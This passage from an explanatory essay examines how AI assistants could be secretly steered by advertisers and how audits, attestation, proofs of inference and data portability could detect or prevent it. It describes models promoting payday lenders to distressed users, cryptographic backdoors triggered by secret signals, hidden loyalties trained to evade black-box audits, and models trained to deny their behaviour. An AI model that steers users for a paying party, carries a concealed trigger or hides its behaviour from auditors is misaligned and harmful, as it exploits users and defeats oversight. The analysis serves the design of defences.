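| 35.1% | 3.6 million |

An effect as large as the one in the drug experiment takes few runs to detect. Detecting a shift of one percentage point takes 150 times as many, but a shift that small could still be valuable. If ten million people a year asked about loans, it would send another 100,000 of them to Lender A.

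The auditor also has to rule out other explanations, such as a model's tendency to pick whichever option comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shopping assistants, balanced both the order of the products and which product carried the seller's cue. The audit included 113,472 trials at a range of price differences, and its code is published so that others can repeat it on new models.

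Testing a live service is harder for outsiders because they can't switch an ad campaign on and off. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial prompts in a test of 50,000. If ads changed the answer only when one was due to appear, a 12.6-point shift in a quarter of the runs would average out to about 3 points across all runs. The auditor would then need about 3,700 runs in each group to detect it, instead of 240. Comparing free accounts that have ads with free accounts that have turned them off would also be inconclusive, because the ad-free option has fewer tools.

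To make its promise credible, a developer could give auditors a switch, but it would also have to show that it wasn't giving them special treatment. Anonymous routing would help by preventing the developer from recognizing auditors and giving them cleaner answers.

### What separation leaves open

A system can pass every paired test and still steer people. If the developer trained its model to prefer Lender A, the model will recommend Lender A whether or not the campaign is running, so the paired answers will match.

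Training on ad clicks could gradually create such a preference. OpenAI selects ads partly by users' past interactions with ads. This doesn't affect the answers as long as the records stay in the ad system. But if the team training the next model uses them, that model may learn to write answers that lead to clicks. Each version would satisfy non-interference, even as successive versions became better at selling.

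Attested training could narrow this gap. The training program runs inside a TEE and commits to hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced, so a developer could show that its click records were not among the data. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), this has so far worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model. The public can fully verify the result only if the developer releases its data, code and weights; otherwise, the developer would have to show them to an auditor. Even then, the developer could train several versions honestly and release the one that earned the most.

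Non-interference also doesn't restrict where ads appear. An assistant could give someone frank advice about debt and show an ad for an expensive loan underneath. The advice would be independent of the ad, but the developer would still profit from the user's distress. Preventing this requires rules about which conversations may carry ads and a way to audit the program that applies them.

### Fixing the model and its instructions

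The system prompt is the easiest means of steering, because a developer can rewrite it in minutes. In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

A few words can also direct a model to exploit people in trouble. In one experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and a user then described being in financial distress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. Ten open-weight models, some released in 2026, did so in 95.8% of 1,000 trials.

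Anyone who read a system prompt that told a model to exploit users would see the problem, so a developer could publish its system prompt and a hash of its model's weights in a transparency log. The server would include both in its attestation, and users' phones would reject any prompt or weights that weren't in the log. The developer could still change the prompt or give one user a special version, but it would have to log the change publicly.

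Some of what the model reads has to differ between users, such as the date, memories and search results. A developer could publish a template with marked gaps and let each user see what filled the gaps in their own copy. But it could still use the gaps to steer users, for instance by adding a false memory that the user likes Lender A or by making its search engine return Lender A's pages. The programs that fill the gaps would therefore need the same scrutiny as the template.

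Developers have adopted parts of this. Meta logs only hashes of Private Processing's models and prompts. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts, but users can't check that the servers are using them. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of each request and reply, but states that these don't prove which weights ran or that there were no hidden prompts.

### Proving which model ran

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance through mathematics, so it would hold even if the developer had tampered with every machine in the data centre.

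The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce it from the user's prompt. The proof system expresses the calculation as equations, and the user's device tests random combinations of them. A false answer would fail almost any such test. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, and creating one takes longer.

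*DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time would take about 18 days. The actual time would probably be shorter, because a prover can in principle check all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is designed to prove training, took 131 seconds to prove a pass over 512 tokens with a model of the same size. Making the model 104 times larger increased the time by a factor of only 8.3. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, which lets many machines share the work.

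Two minutes of proving for a few hundred words is still far too slow to do for every answer, and leading models are much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The server commits to all its intermediate results, which takes about 6 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, and then reveals only the results along one path through the model. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it checks only part of the calculation.

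A developer could also commit to every calculation but produce full proofs for only a random 1% of answers, which someone else would choose after the commitment. If the developer secretly used a different model for 500 answers, the chance of at least one being checked would be 99%. With only ten altered answers, the chance would be about 10%, so random checks deter mass steering much better than they deter an attempt to influence one politician. Letting users demand a proof of any answer they find suspicious would help deter these smaller attempts.

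These proofs cover only the calculation the developer has described. If the description leaves out the system prompt, the server can add one. The proofs also keep the developer's weights secret from the user, but the developer can still see the user's prompt. Protecting both users' data and their attention would therefore still require sealed hardware or encrypted computation.

### Hidden preferences in a fixed model

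Proving that a model hasn't changed doesn't show that it was fair to begin with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a bias that no practical test will find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when the input contains a secret signal. It can then charge applicants to learn how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the program will approve them.

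To detect the signal, the program checks whether certain details of the application form a valid digital signature on the rest, and approves the loan if they do. Only someone with the company's private key can produce such a signature. The bank could test millions of applications without finding one that the program treats differently than an honest version would, because finding one would mean forging a signature.

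This method hides the backdoor from people who can only test the program. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers it starts from. Language models are far more complex and are trained differently, so this doesn't prove that a backdoor could be hidden equally well in them. But it does mean we can't assume that publishing a model's weights will expose every bias in it.

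The available remedies are limited. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little more training by the buyer. Adding random noise to each input may destroy the signal if the defender knows roughly how large it is. A trainer could prove that it followed a standard procedure with random numbers it hadn't manipulated, but this is much harder when customers are also paying for the trainer's expertise, as an AI developer's customers are. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without having to detect them.

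A developer that wants to earn commissions from millions of people needs its model to often favour the lender that pays them, so a backdoor that hardly ever activates is of little use. An auditor can look for a frequent preference by showing the model two loan offers and swapping the lenders' names. A preference doesn't prove steering, since the model may favour a lender because of its good reputation. Backdoors suit narrower schemes, such as one where a lender places a secret signal on its website and the assistant recommends that lender whenever it reads the page. An auditor using made-up loan offers would miss this because the offers wouldn't contain the signal.

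In experiments, auditors have had mixed success at finding preferences that lack cryptographic protection. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

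The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because these showed up in ordinary answers. This is encouraging, since they are among the behaviours a commercial developer would be most tempted to allow. But the best tool's advantage largely disappeared with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a newer model might do better.

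Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model rarely discovered its secret loyalty, even when they knew which party to ask about, whereas checks of the training data did reveal it. Auditors looking for paid influence know that advertisers are the most likely beneficiaries, but this would help them more with favouritism that shows up in ordinary answers than with a loyalty hidden this well. Testing for each of ChatGPT's 100,000 advertisers, with 240 runs in each of two groups, would take 48 million runs, so it would make sense to start with the biggest spenders.

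Audits are more useful when the model is fixed, because their results stay valid until its hash changes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside a TEE, which would let users confirm that the model they are using is the one that passed, without the developer revealing its weights.

### Moving control to the user

Users can also rely less on the developer. The developer can't change a local model to suit a new advertiser if updates are switched off, though the model keeps any preference it already has. People who need a stronger hosted model could reach it through an app made by someone other than the developer. The app could send the same question to models from three developers and show where their answers differ, remove ads from the text, or rank the options itself. Before every recommendation, it could also automatically ask for a neutral table, the request that worked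 so well in *Just Ask for a Table*.

General-purpose clients of this kind exist, but software that removes ads woven into answers is still at the research stage. Clients also depend on developers for access, and a developer that earns money from ads has good reason to charge them more or shut them out. A client that sends a user's question to three companies exposes it to all three. The client could also take commissions of its own. Comparison doesn't help everyone, either. *Just Ask for a Table* concludes that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve the problem of assistants promoting payday loans to people in distress.

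Another option is to choose ads on the user's device. The device would download a batch of ads, pick one based on the conversation stored there, and report only noisy totals. This would stop the developer from using conversations to build advertising profiles, but the device could still pick an exploitative ad.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google tried something similar on the web. Its Privacy Sandbox, announced in 2019, was meant to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow people from site to site. Chrome itself would work out a person's interests, run the ad auction, and send advertisers only limited or noisy reports.

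The tools became generally available in 2023 and 2024, when Google still planned to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome. In mid-2024 it decided to keep the cookies. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of the Sandbox, citing "low levels of adoption" (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Britain's competition authority released Google from its commitments about the project the same day, according to AdExchanger.

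For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. They found that use of the Sandbox had begun to fall well before the announcement. Among sites where they had accepted cookies, the share using the browser's ad auction fell from about 8% to almost nothing. Of 265 organizations registered to use the restricted tools, only 41 were using any Sandbox tool by the end of the study. About 75% of websites still used traditional third-party cookies that persist between visits. Earlier research had found ways to identify people through the new tools, so the privacy gain was smaller than it looked.

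Advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old ones kept working. Firefox did better by separating third-party cookies by website, which stops an advertising company from using the same cookie to follow someone from one site to another. This fits Schelling's argument that giving up an option is more convincing than keeping it and offering a better alternative.

An AI developer that runs its own ad system could move ad selection onto phones more easily than Google could, because it wouldn't have to persuade thousands of other companies. It could also reverse the move just as easily. If its servers still received every conversation, it would, like Google, be offering a private method while keeping a more profitable one available.

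### Making it easy to leave

A user whose assistant remembers two years of conversations loses a lot by switching to a rival. If users can take their chat history and the assistant's stored memories with them in a form that other assistants can read, a developer caught steering its users will lose more customers. In the earlier formula, portability raises L, what the developer loses if caught, without requiring any change to the model.

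Several assistants already let users download their chats, and the GDPR gives people in the European Union a right to receive, in machine-readable form, data they have provided. That right doesn't clearly extend to what a company has inferred about them, which may be the most useful part of an assistant's memory. A portable memory also needs protection, because it can reveal a user's worries to the next company or to a thief. Users will leave over steering only if they learn about it, so portability works best alongside audits that can detect it.

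### The four tests

The table applies the four tests to these designs. The status column refers to AI assistants unless it says otherwise.

| Design | Status | Does it remove the option to steer? | Can outsiders see it? | Who can reverse it? | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ad system, as in ChatGPT | Deployed | No | No | The developer | Everything, if the developer breaks its promise |
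| Attested ad separation | Proposed | Only for advertisers' data reaching the answer | Yes, if the code is public | The developer, through a logged update | Trained preferences and harmful ad placement |
| Logged model hash and published prompt | Partly deployed | No, but changes become visible | Yes | The developer, publicly | Preferences already in the model |
| Proofs of inference | Prototype | Only for secretly swapping the model | Yes, anyone can check a proof | The developer, by no longer supplying them | Preferences already in the model |
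| Attested training | Prototype, for small models and fine-tuning | Only for using undeclared data | Fully only if data, code and weights are public | The developer, at the next training run | The choice of which version to release |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Prototype | No | Yes, if auditors can publish | The developer, by withdrawing access | Rare or well-hidden behaviour |
| Independent client | Deployed, but ad removal is a prototype | No, but users can get round it | Yes, if its code is public | The developer, by refusing access | Bias that all the models share |
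| Ads chosen on the device | Proposed, and mostly retired on the web | No | Yes, if researchers can inspect the app | Whoever updates the app | The answer itself |
| Portable memory | Partly deployed | No, but it makes steering riskier | Yes, users can try it | The developer, except where the law requires it | Steering that nobody discovers |

Attested ad separation is probably the most practical addition for a company like OpenAI, which already runs its ads on a separate system and is testing sealed inference with businesses. The company would have to publish the code that connects the two systems, but could keep its model weights secret.
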